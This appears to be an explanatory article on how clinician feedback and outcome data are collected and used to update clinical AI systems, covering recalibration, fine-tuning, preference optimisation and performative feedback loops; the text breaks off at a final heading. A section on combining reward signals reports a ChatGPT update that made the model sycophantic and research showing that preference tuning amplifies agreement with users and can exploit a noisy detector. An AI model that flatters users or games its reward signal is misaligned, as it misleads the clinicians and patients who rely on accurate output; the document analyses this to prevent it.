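# Clinician Feedback After Deployment and the Reliability of Clinical AI

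## What clinician feedback is and how it is collected

Clinician feedback is the information that doctors, nurses and other health workers provide about a clinical AI system while they use it in patient care. A clinical AI system is software that uses a learned model to make predictions, read images, draft text or give advice. Feedback is explicit when a clinician deliberately gives a judgement through a rating, click or comment. It is implicit when someone infers a judgement from what the clinician did, such as deleting sentences from a draft. Hospitals and vendors use both kinds, along with performance data (measurements of the system in use, such as error rates, delays and patient outcomes), to decide what to change.

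Four kinds of system recur in the research. Risk predictors estimate the chance of a future event. *Health care AI, intended to save money*, a January 2025 KFF Health News report, describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System that estimates cancer patients' chances of dying and prompts their oncologists to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life preferences. Image readers mark or classify findings, such as a suspected polyp on colonoscopy video. Drafting systems write documentation. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe Hyperscribe, which turns the audio of a visit into entries in the patient's electronic record. Several of them work for Canvas Medical, the company behind Hyperscribe. Advice systems propose a next step. Decision2Care, the agent in *Auditable Clinical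 Support with Decision Agents* (2026), picks from a fixed set of options and proposes an order, which the clinician can approve, modify or reject. Its developers have so far evaluated it only on past cases.

Any of these systems can get worse after launch, even if nobody changes the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists the usual causes as changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding systems, how common a disease is, or the data that other hospital systems send in. A routine check found that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Pennsylvania algorithm had become seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

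Vendors also cause changes. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University points out in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that systems built on large language models go through frequent model revisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it deteriorates at one hospital, with one generation of endoscopes or for one group of patients.

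### Six ways to collect a judgement

Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that clinicians notice context-specific failures that automated monitoring misses, and that hospitals should therefore build feedback into routine work. The paper is a commentary with no original data, but its recommendation seems right. Every feedback interface takes some of a clinician's time, and the quick ones leave out a lot of information.

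The quickest form of feedback is a rating button, usually a thumb up or down or a row of stars beside the output. It takes a second or two to use and records a single value. Nobody can tell afterwards what the clinician was rating, because accuracy, style and a long wait for the output can all affect the same rating. One Hyperscribe user praised the history and the mental status exam in a note but complained that the plan was only one sentence long. A thumb up or down would have recorded either the praise or the complaint, but not both.

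A clinician who clicks agree or disagree is judging one model output, such as "this is a polyp" or "this patient is at high risk." Developers can easily reuse the click as a label for the case. Answering honestly takes more work than it appears to, because the clinician has to go back to the image or chart and form her own view. The click doesn't record how sure she was or whether she formed her view before or after seeing the output. A disagreement shows only that the clinician and the model differ, so someone still has to find out which of them was wrong.

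Free-text comments carry the most information per item, but they also take the most work, both for the clinician who types them and for whoever reads and sorts them. Shah and colleagues sorted 107 comments from live use into five themes. Twenty-two of the comments concerned the controls and the workflow, such as a recording that the user could not stop while it was paused, a problem unrelated to the quality of the model. Free text is useful because it lets people report problems for which no designer had made a button. However, comments cannot show how common a fault is, because we don't know how many other clinicians met it and wrote nothing.

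When a system issues an alert or proposes an order, the clinician can override it, and many interfaces then show a menu of reasons to choose from. The override is implicit feedback, and the chosen reason is explicit feedback. Choosing a reason takes little effort, but the menu appears just when the clinician wants to move on, so a hurried user may well pick the first item. An override is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a correct sepsis alert can still be useless if the patient is already on antibiotics. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a review from Deakin University in Australia, notes that clinicians often override when a prediction conflicts with their own judgement, and also when the system gives too little explanation. Only the conflict in judgement bears on whether the prediction was right.

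A clinician's edits to a draft provide feedback without extra work, because she has to correct the note anyway before she signs it. The system stores the draft and the signed version, and the difference between them records what she changed but not why. A deletion may remove a false statement or wording she dislikes, and an addition may contain information the model could not have had, such as an examination finding that nobody said aloud. Clinicians' preferences also differ. Some Hyperscribe users found their notes close to a transcript, while others found them too compressed.

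Text that a clinician left unedited is even harder to interpret. Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, told TechTarget that notes drafted by AI often need correcting and that mistakes can stay in if the clinician ignores them. A clinician may leave a sentence alone because it is correct, because they were busy and skimmed past it, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. A March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology raises the same difficulty for AI systems in general. According to *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026), the report concludes that usage data do not reliably reveal what users intended, and that feedback mechanisms often yield biased signals or too little data.

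Later outcomes, such as a biopsy result, a readmission or a death, are performance data rather than opinion. Collecting them requires little work from the clinician at the time, but hospital staff have to link them to the original output, and they come late. Nobody can fully score a prediction of death within six months until six months have passed. Many outputs never lead to an outcome to check them against. A wrong family history, for example, can sit in a chart for years without consequence. Even when there is an outcome, it doesn't show what would have happened if the clinician had not seen the output and acted on it.

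Checking outcomes, such as later deaths, can reveal cases where an algorithm should have produced an output but didn't, as happened with the Pennsylvania algorithm. The other five interfaces are likely to miss these cases. Ratings, clicks, overrides and edits all require an output, and an oncologist who receives no nudge has nothing to rate and little reason to comment.

Deliberate sampling helps with the same problem. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which covers AI coaching between therapy sessions, advises professionals to ask how often humans review conversations and how those conversations are selected. It says that ad hoc review will probably miss important failures, while reviewing every message would exhaust the reviewers and cause new errors.

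### What to store with each item of feedback

A complaint is useful to engineers only if they can trace it to a cause. In one case from Hyperscribe, a clinician reported that a note had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team traced the error to vague instructions about speakers in the prompt (the standing text that tells the model what to do), then rewrote the prompt and switched to a different speech-to-text provider. To trace an error this way, a team needs the transcript, the note and the prompt in use that day, because the clinician's comment alone doesn't show whether the problem came from the recording, the transcription, the model or the prompt.

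The table compares the six most useful fields in a feedback record with the minimum that US rules require certified health-record software to export. That minimum is taken from *Decision support interventions* (2024), the federal guide to the certification criterion.

| Field | What an investigator can do with it | Nearest field in the US minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Match the complaint to a particular model, prompt or alert threshold | None |
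| Input | Look for missing or wrong data, and run the case again | None |
| Output | See the exact score, mark or text that the clinician judged | Intervention |
| Time | Work out which results had arrived, and what else changed that week | Date |
| User | Separate one person's preference from a shared problem | User, with location |
| Outcome | Help to settle whether the clinician or the model was right | None; the rule asks for the action taken |

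If a doctor reports that a risk score was far too low, an engineer can rerun the stored version of the model on the stored input. If the score differs from the one the doctor saw, something went wrong between the model and the screen. If the score is the same and a laboratory value is missing from the input, the fault lies in the data feed. If the score is the same and the input is complete, the model is probably wrong, though the doctor may be mistaken, and the patient's later course may help show which. A language model can produce different wording from the same input, so its original output must be stored too.

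The US minimum also includes any feedback the user gave. But the clause covers only what the rule calls evidence-based interventions, such as an alert that encodes a guideline, and not predictive tools. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), an official leaflet on the same rule, leaves clinicians and developers to decide together which actions are appropriate, so override data from two hospitals may not be comparable.

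Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* both report that a revision to the wider rule, effective on December 28, 2026, removes the requirements on "source attributes". For predictive tools, these attributes included how, and how often, someone monitors the tool's validity and updates it. Hospitals that want this information will presumably have to require it in their contracts.

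Model version is the field hospitals are most likely to lack, because the vendor controls it. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a governance framework published in August 2026, recommends that each institution keep its own record of the deployed version and a log of changes. For advice systems, the output field can hold more than the final recommendation. Decision2Care stores the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to every option, so a reviewer can go through a missed diagnosis step by step, much as doctors do at a morbidity and mortality conference. With the chart on file, researchers can also delete a test result, rerun the case and see whether the recommendation depended on it.

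Some performance data describe the system as a whole. Siontis and colleagues list accuracy, calibration (how well predicted risks match observed rates) and latency (the delay before an output appears). These measurements can detect faults that users never see. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note hit at least one error, but most of these succeeded after automatic retries, which brought the effective completion rate to 99.6%. A team that relied on complaints would have heard about at most the remaining 0.4%.

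### Feedback with and without retraining

Once a hospital has the data, it can use them to retrain the model or leave the model as it is. The Deakin review, published in March 2026, organises the field around that choice.

In retraining, clinicians' corrections become new training examples. In one variant, active learning, the system sends cases for human review only when its confidence is low. This saves clinicians a great deal of labelling, but confident mistakes do not reach a reviewer this way. Retraining also takes time and computing power, and the new model must be validated again and may lose abilities the old one had.

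Without retraining, the plainest use of feedback is the override, which protects the patient at hand. The review's objection is that if nobody feeds overrides back, the model goes on making the same mistake. Its own proposal is what it calls moderation, where a clinician steers a fixed model as it runs, in one of three ways:

- Output moderation: she reviews the prediction and adjusts it before anyone acts on it.
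- Input moderation: she raises or lowers the importance of particular features, or supplies an additional input.
- Internal moderation: she changes preset controls such as a decision threshold or a confidence setting, while the learned weights stay as they were.

The advantages of moderation are that it takes effect immediately and that a mistaken correction cannot corrupt the trained model. The review acknowledges that moderation may require more thought from clinicians than a simple override, and that changing internal controls can make a system behave in ways its validation did not cover. Regulators might then doubt that the system is still the fixed product they assessed. As safeguards, the review suggests limiting each adjustment, keeping full logs and making changes reversible. The distinction between the two halves of the scheme is less clear than it appears, because a threshold that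 stays changed affects every later patient even if nobody retrains the model.

The reviewers searched Scopus and PubMed for work since 2020 and found 3,466 records, or 3,012 after removing duplicates. They assessed 1,630 in full, and 15 studies met their criteria. Five of the 15 used feedback for retraining, and the other ten only let clinicians check or override the output. None tested the moderation scheme, which remains a concept.

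Even 15 overstates the number of systems in use. CLARUS, one of the five, is a prototype that users explored with a synthetic dataset and a set of kidney cancer data. Another, COVID-Net Biochem, involved clinicians during model development, according to the review. But the search required phrases like "human in the loop", "feedback loop" or "explainable AI", so it would have missed a hospital's report on alert overrides that didn't use them. The figure is reasonable evidence that few researchers publish on the subject under those names, but weak evidence of how many hospitals collect feedback.

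In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews and found consistent recommendations for monitoring after deployment, but little mature evidence from systems in routine care. They caution that the reviews' sources partly overlap, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 25 independent findings would be.

### Two meanings of "feedback loop"

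People who run these systems usually use "feedback loop" to mean a process of improvement in which they collect feedback, change the system, and observe it again. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* gives some signs that a loop is working: reviewers' findings lead to changes in decision thresholds and responses, and automated and human evaluations increasingly agree. It calls oversight without such a loop "monitoring without learning". Growing agreement seems the weakest of these signs, because an automated evaluator tuned to match its reviewers will also match their mistakes.

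Machine learning researchers also use the same phrase for an unintended effect, in which a model learns from data its own outputs have influenced. Suppose a system flags a patient for sepsis, a doctor starts antibiotics early, and the patient recovers without meeting the definition of sepsis. The hospital's records now contain a patient with all the warning signs but no sepsis. If developers retrain the model on enough records of this kind, it may give the next such patient a lower score, and the alert that protected earlier patients may not fire.

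The two can happen in the same hospital at the same time, and retraining more often to improve the model can make the second problem worse. Drafting systems are also vulnerable, because the signed note that a vendor treats as the correct answer began as the model's own draft. Any text the clinician left unchanged goes back into training as if she had written it.

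## How feedback is turned into a change in the system

An engineer can often address a complaint by changing a sentence in a prompt or moving an alert threshold. More extensive changes, such as retraining on signed notes, need more data and make it harder to trace which piece of feedback caused which change. All the methods below change what engineers call the policy, the whole rule that maps patient information to an output. The policy usually consists of a model together with its prompts and thresholds.

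### Prompts and thresholds

The simplest change is to rewrite a prompt, as the Hyperscribe team did when a note attributed a father's psychiatric history to his child. The main advantage is speed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear rather than what was accurate. The company changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous model on Monday, and that took about 24 hours.

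Thresholds are just as quick to change. If a false alarm does harm c and a missed case does harm m, alerting does less expected harm than not alerting whenever the predicted risk is above c / (c + m). A hospital that thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore alert above 10%. Complaints about too many alerts are evidence that c is higher than the hospital assumed. If the hospital doubles c, the threshold rises to 2/11, or about 18%, and all doctors stop getting alerts for patients with a risk between 10% and 18%, including doctors who never complained.

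Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, urges caution about quick updates to software that outlines organs and lesions on scans. He calls updates from a single, possibly mistaken correction a structural hazard, and argues that being able to reverse an adaptation matters more than making it quickly. He would also apply a correction to later cases only if other readers reproduce it. The paper is a perspective without experiments, but its advice is easy to follow when changing a prompt, because a team can keep the old wording and ask a second clinician before switching.

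### Recalibration

A risk predictor can put patients in the right order and still give risks that are too high or too low. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to match observed rates without relearning the whole model. A common form is:

logit p′ = a + b · logit p

Here p is the risk the model predicts and p′ is the corrected risk. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Changing a raises or lowers all the risks, while changing b spreads them out or brings them closer together. An analyst estimates both by fitting the equation to data from recent patients whose outcomes the hospital knows.

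Suppose 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Leaving b at 1 and setting a to about 0.81 raises a prediction of 10% to 20%. It also raises 50% to 69%, so the analyst has to check that the model also underestimated the odds for high-risk patients by the same factor. If the model was overconfident instead, with predictions too close to 0% and 100%, b should be below 1. With a at 0 and b at 0.5, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%.

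Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs data from far fewer patients than retraining does. But as long as the slope b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so a model that ranks a dying patient below a healthy one will still do so. Recalibration also uses patient outcomes, and clinicians' opinions affect it only when a complaint prompts someone to check the model. Because the observed outcome rates include the effect of any treatment that the predictions led to, a useful model can appear to overestimate risk.

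### Fine-tuning on edited drafts

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on examples of correct answers. For a drafting system, each example pairs x, the information the model had, with y, the note the clinician signed. The model's policy π produces y from x with probability π(y | x). Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −ln π(y | x), which makes the signed notes as probable as possible. Training treats every word of y as correct, including any text the clinician skimmed past.

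The clinician's own additions cause a different problem. Suppose a doctor adds a potassium result that the laboratory has just phoned through. The note is now better, but the model could not have got the number from its input x. Training on the edited note teaches the model that notes of this kind contain a potassium result, and the next draft may well contain an invented one. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins and the medical documentation company Abridge, describes a method for avoiding this. It separates grounded edits, which the information given to the model supports, from ungrounded ones, and undoes the ungrounded edits before training.

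A language model first splits the difference between the draft and the final note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose. It then compares each edit with the patient's earlier notes and labels it. The model also records whether the edit changes clinical content, and whether it reflects a general improvement or one clinician's taste, such as bullet points over prose. Finally, the team reverses the unwanted edits by removing inserted text and restoring deleted or replaced text. A stricter version of this filter also reverses edits that reflect personal taste.

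The training target is then a note that no clinician signed, and it can contain a statement the clinician knew to be false. For example, if the chart lists a penicillin allergy but the patient has told the doctor that it was a mistake, the doctor will delete the allergy from the draft and the filter will restore it. That is the right target for a model that has only the chart, but the doctor still has to read the draft. The labels are also imperfect. In one test, the labelling model agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded in 117 of 150 cases, but on whether an edit was personal or general it agreed in only 13 of 25, which is about chance.

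### Preference tuning

Fine-tuning needs a correct answer to copy, whereas preference tuning needs only a judgment of which of two outputs is better. A vendor can ask clinicians to compare two drafts, or it can treat the signed note as preferred over the original draft. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used rewritten answers in this way, pairing a doctor's original answer to a patient, as the rejected version, with a more soothing rewrite.

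A preference pair records which of two texts was preferred, but not which of their differences mattered. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) raises this objection about reports on medical images, where important findings are mixed up with clinically meaningless variations in wording. If the preferred report mentions a small pneumothorax and also happens to use shorter sentences, training rewards both the finding and the shorter sentences.

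Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each output y for input x has a hidden score r(x, y), called its reward. The probability that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. The probability that raters prefer one draft to another depends only on the difference between the two drafts' rewards. If raters prefer one draft 70% of the time, its reward must be higher than the other's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

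Developers can now train a reward model, which predicts these scores from the comparisons. Writing y⁺ for the preferred output in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one, they choose the model that makes −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) smallest on average. The next step is policy optimisation, which changes the policy so that it scores higher on a stated objective. Here the objective to maximise is:

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

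E(r(x, y)) is the average reward when inputs x come from real use and the policy π generates the outputs y. The reference model π₀ is the model before tuning. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over outputs from π. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty is included because the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those that people compared.

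This objective has an exact solution, which gives each output y the probability π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities for input x add up to 1. Optimisation with a small β can greatly exaggerate a preference. If the reference model writes the draft that 70% of raters preferred and its rival equally often, the tuned model writes the preferred draft 70% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it writes that draft almost every time, about 4,800 times for each time it writes the rival.

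Rafailov and colleagues' own contribution was to remove the separate reward model. They rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). Z(x) is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which developers minimise over all the pairs:

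L(y⁺, y⁻) = −ln σ( β ln(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β ln(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Training raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. The push is strongest on pairs where the current policy's ranking disagrees with the label. This is efficient when the labels are right, but when a hurried clinician clicks the wrong draft, a policy that had ranked the pair correctly gets an especially strong push in the wrong direction.

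Comparisons also go out of date. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese messaging service WeChat, shows that how strongly training pushes a model towards one answer over another depends on the gap between their scores. As the model improves, its answers become closer in quality, so the gaps shrink. A reward model fitted to clinicians' views of last year's drafts may therefore help little in choosing between this year's.

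### Learning from logged decisions

Alerting and advice systems leave a different kind of record, consisting of the patient's data, the action taken and what happened next. Developers would like to know from these logs how a new policy would have performed, before any patient meets it. The usual tool is the inverse-propensity estimate:

V(π) = (1/n) · Σ (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)) · Rᵢ

V(π) is the estimated value of the new policy π, and the sum Σ runs over n logged cases. In case i, xᵢ is what the system knew about the patient, aᵢ is the action taken and Rᵢ is the result as a number, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death. The old policy μ took that action with probability μ(aᵢ | xᵢ), known as the propensity, and the new one would take it with probability π(aᵢ | xᵢ). Suppose the old system alerted for a random 20% of a group of patients and the new one would alert for 80%. Each logged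 alert counts four times and each case without an alert counts a quarter, so the weighted log has the mix of actions the new policy would have produced.

The method fails where the new policy would take an action that the old one never took. Suppose the old system never alerted below a risk of 10% and the new one would always alert from 5% upwards. For patients between 5% and 10%, the log contains only cases without an alert. Since the new policy would always alert for these patients, each case gets a weight of zero and drops out of the sum. If R counts harms as negative numbers, the new policy will appear to do no harm in this group, even though nobody has tested it there. Collecting more logs from the old system doesn't help, because it never alerts for these patients.

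Rare actions cause a milder version of the same problem. If the old policy took an action 1% of the time and the new one always would, each such case has a weight of 100, and a few unusual patients can determine the result. The propensities may also be unknown. Engineers can look up the probabilities behind a program's random choices, but they have to estimate a doctor's from the chart. If she chose a treatment because the patient looked grey, and nobody wrote that down, the estimated effect of the treatment will also reflect how ill the patient already was.

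*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* gives the dosing of fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis as an example of learning from past records, and suggests expert oversight to reduce the risk of unsafe recommendations. Experts can rule out a dangerous dose, but they can't tell from past records how patients would respond to a dose that no one gave. A small, supervised trial of that dose may be the only way to learn its effects.

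### Objectives, floors and separate checks

Ratings and edits reflect what clinicians liked. Developers can include performance data in the training objective, use them to set a minimum that every update must meet, or keep them out of training and use them as a separate check.

The simplest choice is to make the objective a weighted sum, for instance approval plus w times accuracy, but this lets a gain in approval offset a loss of accuracy. For example, if clinicians approve of 70% of the current system's notes and 98% of the statements in them are grounded, a candidate update with 85% approval and 92% grounding wins by 177 to 168 under equal weights, although ungrounded statements have risen from 2% to 8%. A weight above 2.5 on grounding would have blocked it. However, a candidate with still higher approval could require a higher weight, and policy optimisation searches for such candidates.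 A minimum of 97% grounding would reject the candidate with 92% grounding regardless of its approval.

OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update describes a non-clinical case in which combining reward signals went wrong. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which was still in place and had been holding sycophancy in check. In response, OpenAI now treats behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. This is close to a floor, meaning a minimum standard that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

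There is a fair objection that a floor is only a weighted sum in disguise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this. They require that the tuned model agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the reference model does. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the one closest to the ordinary tuned policy is what training would produce after subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the notation used above:

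λ = β · ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. So a suitable weight exists, but it depends on the rewards and on β. If a team fixes the weight in advance, it has to guess the value, and the guess becomes wrong when the ratings or the strength of optimisation change. Fixing the floor instead lets the team recalculate the weight each time. This seems to me the real advantage of a floor, and it holds despite the objection.

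A floor protects only what it measures. A drafting system can meet a floor on grounding by leaving out anything doubtful, so it also needs a floor on completeness. An average score can also stay above its floor while performance falls for one group of patients. The scores themselves often come from a model. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement is noisy, and that a system optimised against it may exploit its errors. Their proposed correction is theoretical, and they have not yet tested it in training.

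This is the reason to keep some measurements out of training. Jeong and colleagues want any gain in agreement with clinicians' notes to count only if grounding has not got worse, which a team can verify with data not used in tuning. The check also has to measure something different from the objective. OpenAI ran a trial with a small number of users before its launch, but the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results looked good, and the company launched even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The WeChat team also tested its model on live users, and reported more searches, more time spent and more positive behaviour. Those figures are independent of the evaluator used in training, but they are weak evidence of whether the answers were true. Even a good check becomes less reliable if a team tries fifty candidate updates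 and keeps the one that scores best on it, because the check has then become part of the objective.

### Random and systematic error

The effect of mistakes in the ratings depends far more on their direction than on their number. Suppose a vendor shows clinicians pairs of drafts, one accurate and one fluent but wrong, and those who read carefully prefer the accurate one 70% of the time.

Without rating errors or bias, the accurate draft in this example would win 70% of its comparisons with the fluent draft. If 20% of the ratings flip at random because people misclick or mix up the two sides, it wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. If instead 30% of the ratings always go to the fluent draft because those raters judge by style and never open the chart, the accurate draft wins 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

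| Ratings | Accurate draft wins | Chance that it has a majority in 100 comparisons | The same in 10,000 | Accurate share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20% flipped at random | 62% | 99% | Over 99% | 99% |
| 30% always favour the fluent draft | 49% | 38% | 2% | 40% |

The values in the last column hold if the reference model writes the two drafts equally often, training fits the observed percentages exactly, and β is 0.1.

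Random flips slow learning. For the expected result to lie two standard errors above 50%, the vendor needs 21 comparisons without flips and about 65 with them, roughly three times as many. Theory gives a similar figure. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the shortfall of a policy trained with its method grows no faster than (1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n), where ε is the share of flipped labels, d the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. With ε at 0.2, keeping the bound the same takes about 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many comparisons.

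Their method replaces the ordinary DPO loss with one that cancels the effect of the flips on average:

L′ = ((1 − ε) · L(y⁺, y⁻) − ε · L(y⁻, y⁺)) / (1 − 2ε)

L(y⁻, y⁺) is the loss the pair would have had with its label reversed. When ε is one half, the formula divides by zero, as it should, because the labels are then pure noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the range of ε that covers most real annotation, so the 20% in the example is at the high end.

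The correction does not work against raters who judge by style, because it assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. More data makes their effect worse. With 100 comparisons the vendor still has a fair chance of picking the accurate draft by luck, but with 10,000 it has almost none. The majority prefers the less accurate draft once the style-driven share passes two sevenths (about 29%), whereas randomly flipped labels would have to reach 50% to have the same effect. Shapira and colleagues find more generally that a consistent preference among raters for agreeable answers can enter the reward, even with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly fitted reward model, and that optimisation then amplifies it.

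Such a bias doesn't require raters to influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement changes under stress. Independent deviations centred on a rater's normal view average out, but a lasting deviation in one direction does not. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not shown that the bias occurs. If it does, clinicians who rate drafts at the end of long shifts would be an obvious group to check.

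Some experiments seem to contradict the example. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on deliberately damaged ratings and found that a systematic shift did very little harm. Random errors did more harm as they increased, although the model was still competitive at 25%. But in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), simulated raters who always scored too high or too low did serious damage, probably because that system had to predict the scores themselves, so a shift in their level counted as error. A rater who is generous to every draft does not distort a comparison between two drafts. The raters in the example do harm because their error depends on the draft's fluency, which the model can learn to produce.

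Random errors are also easier to overcome than the errors found in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that errors in preference data are concentrated in complex or ambiguous cases. An average flip rate of 20% could mean 5% on the easier two thirds of cases and 50% on the hardest third. The vendor would then quickly learn which drafts are better for routine visits, but no number of comparisons would show which are better for the hardest third.

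## Theory and simulation of models that learn from care they influenced

Outcome records can mislead a model even when every entry is correct, because some outcomes depended on what doctors did after seeing the model's predictions. Model-influenced data are records of care that a model's earlier outputs helped to shape.

As in the earlier sepsis example, when an alert prevents the event it predicts, the patient's record shows no event, and the next model trained on such records learns to give similar patients a low score.

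### An alert that switches itself off

Suppose a group of similar patients has a 40% risk of a complication if untreated, and the system alerts when the predicted risk is above 30%. Treatment halves the risk to 20%. Doctors treat 80% of the patients who trigger an alert and, for simplicity, no patients without one. The complication rate with alerts is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

At the end of each year, developers retrain the model on that year's records.

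| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients treated | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | On | 80% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | Off | None | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | On | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | Off | None | 40% |

Among 1,000 such patients a year, 240 have the complication when alerts are on and 400 when they are off. Yearly retraining causes an average of 80 more complications a year than leaving the first model alone. Each model fits its training data perfectly, so checking it against those data would reveal no problem. Recalibration alone would have the same effect, because it also adjusts predictions to match the recorded rate.

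### Settling or oscillating

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens in general. They study "naive updating", in which developers fit a new score to recent records, ignore the effect of the old score on those records, and replace the old score with the new one. For patients with given characteristics, let ρₙ be the score in round n, and let h(ρ) be the event rate that results when doctors respond to a score of ρ. If the new model fits perfectly, then:

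ρₙ₊₁ = h(ρₙ)

A higher score leads to more treatment, which means fewer events, so h slopes downwards. There is therefore exactly one score z at which h(z) = z, meaning that the score equals the event rate that follows once doctors have acted on it.

Updating doesn't always bring the scores to z. If the slope of h at z is −1 or steeper, so that raising the score by one point lowers the event rate by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they started exactly at z. Liley and colleagues also prove that the scores converge if small changes in the score change doctors' actions only slightly, and those changes in action change the risk only slightly.

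In the example, doctors reacted abruptly at 30%. If they instead treat a share of the group equal to the score, ρ, the event rate is 0.4 − 0.2ρ. Successive scores are 40%, 32% and 33.6%, and they settle at about 33.3%.

A settled score may still be a bad guide to treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score might settle at 30%, so the patient would keep getting milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for, however cheap the treatment was. Liley and colleagues show by counterexample that a settled score also need not minimise events for a given treatment budget.

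Their results on settling and oscillating depend on several assumptions:

- Each round has new patients. The mix of patients, the disease and the doctors' response to a given score don't change between rounds.
- Developers use only the latest round. They see patients' characteristics from before any treatment and outcomes from after it.
- A higher score always leads to more treatment, treatment always lowers risk, and both relationships are smooth.
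- Each new model fits its data perfectly.

The alert example violates the third assumption because an abrupt threshold isn't smooth, but a smooth curve would also cause oscillation if it were steep enough. Many teams would violate the second assumption by pooling several years of data, which slows the oscillation but doesn't end it. With equal numbers of patients each year, the pooled rate in the example is 32% after one year of alerts, so the alerts continue, and 29% after two years, so the alerts stop.

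Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting models can appear to perform worse after interventions, and warn that a hospital might therefore reject an improved model. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a general trade-off between changing outcomes through predictions and learning from those outcomes. They also find that retraining on affected samples can improve the guarantees on a model's accuracy, so model-influenced data can still be useful. Their real data come from job training, not medicine.

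### When a wrong prediction comes true

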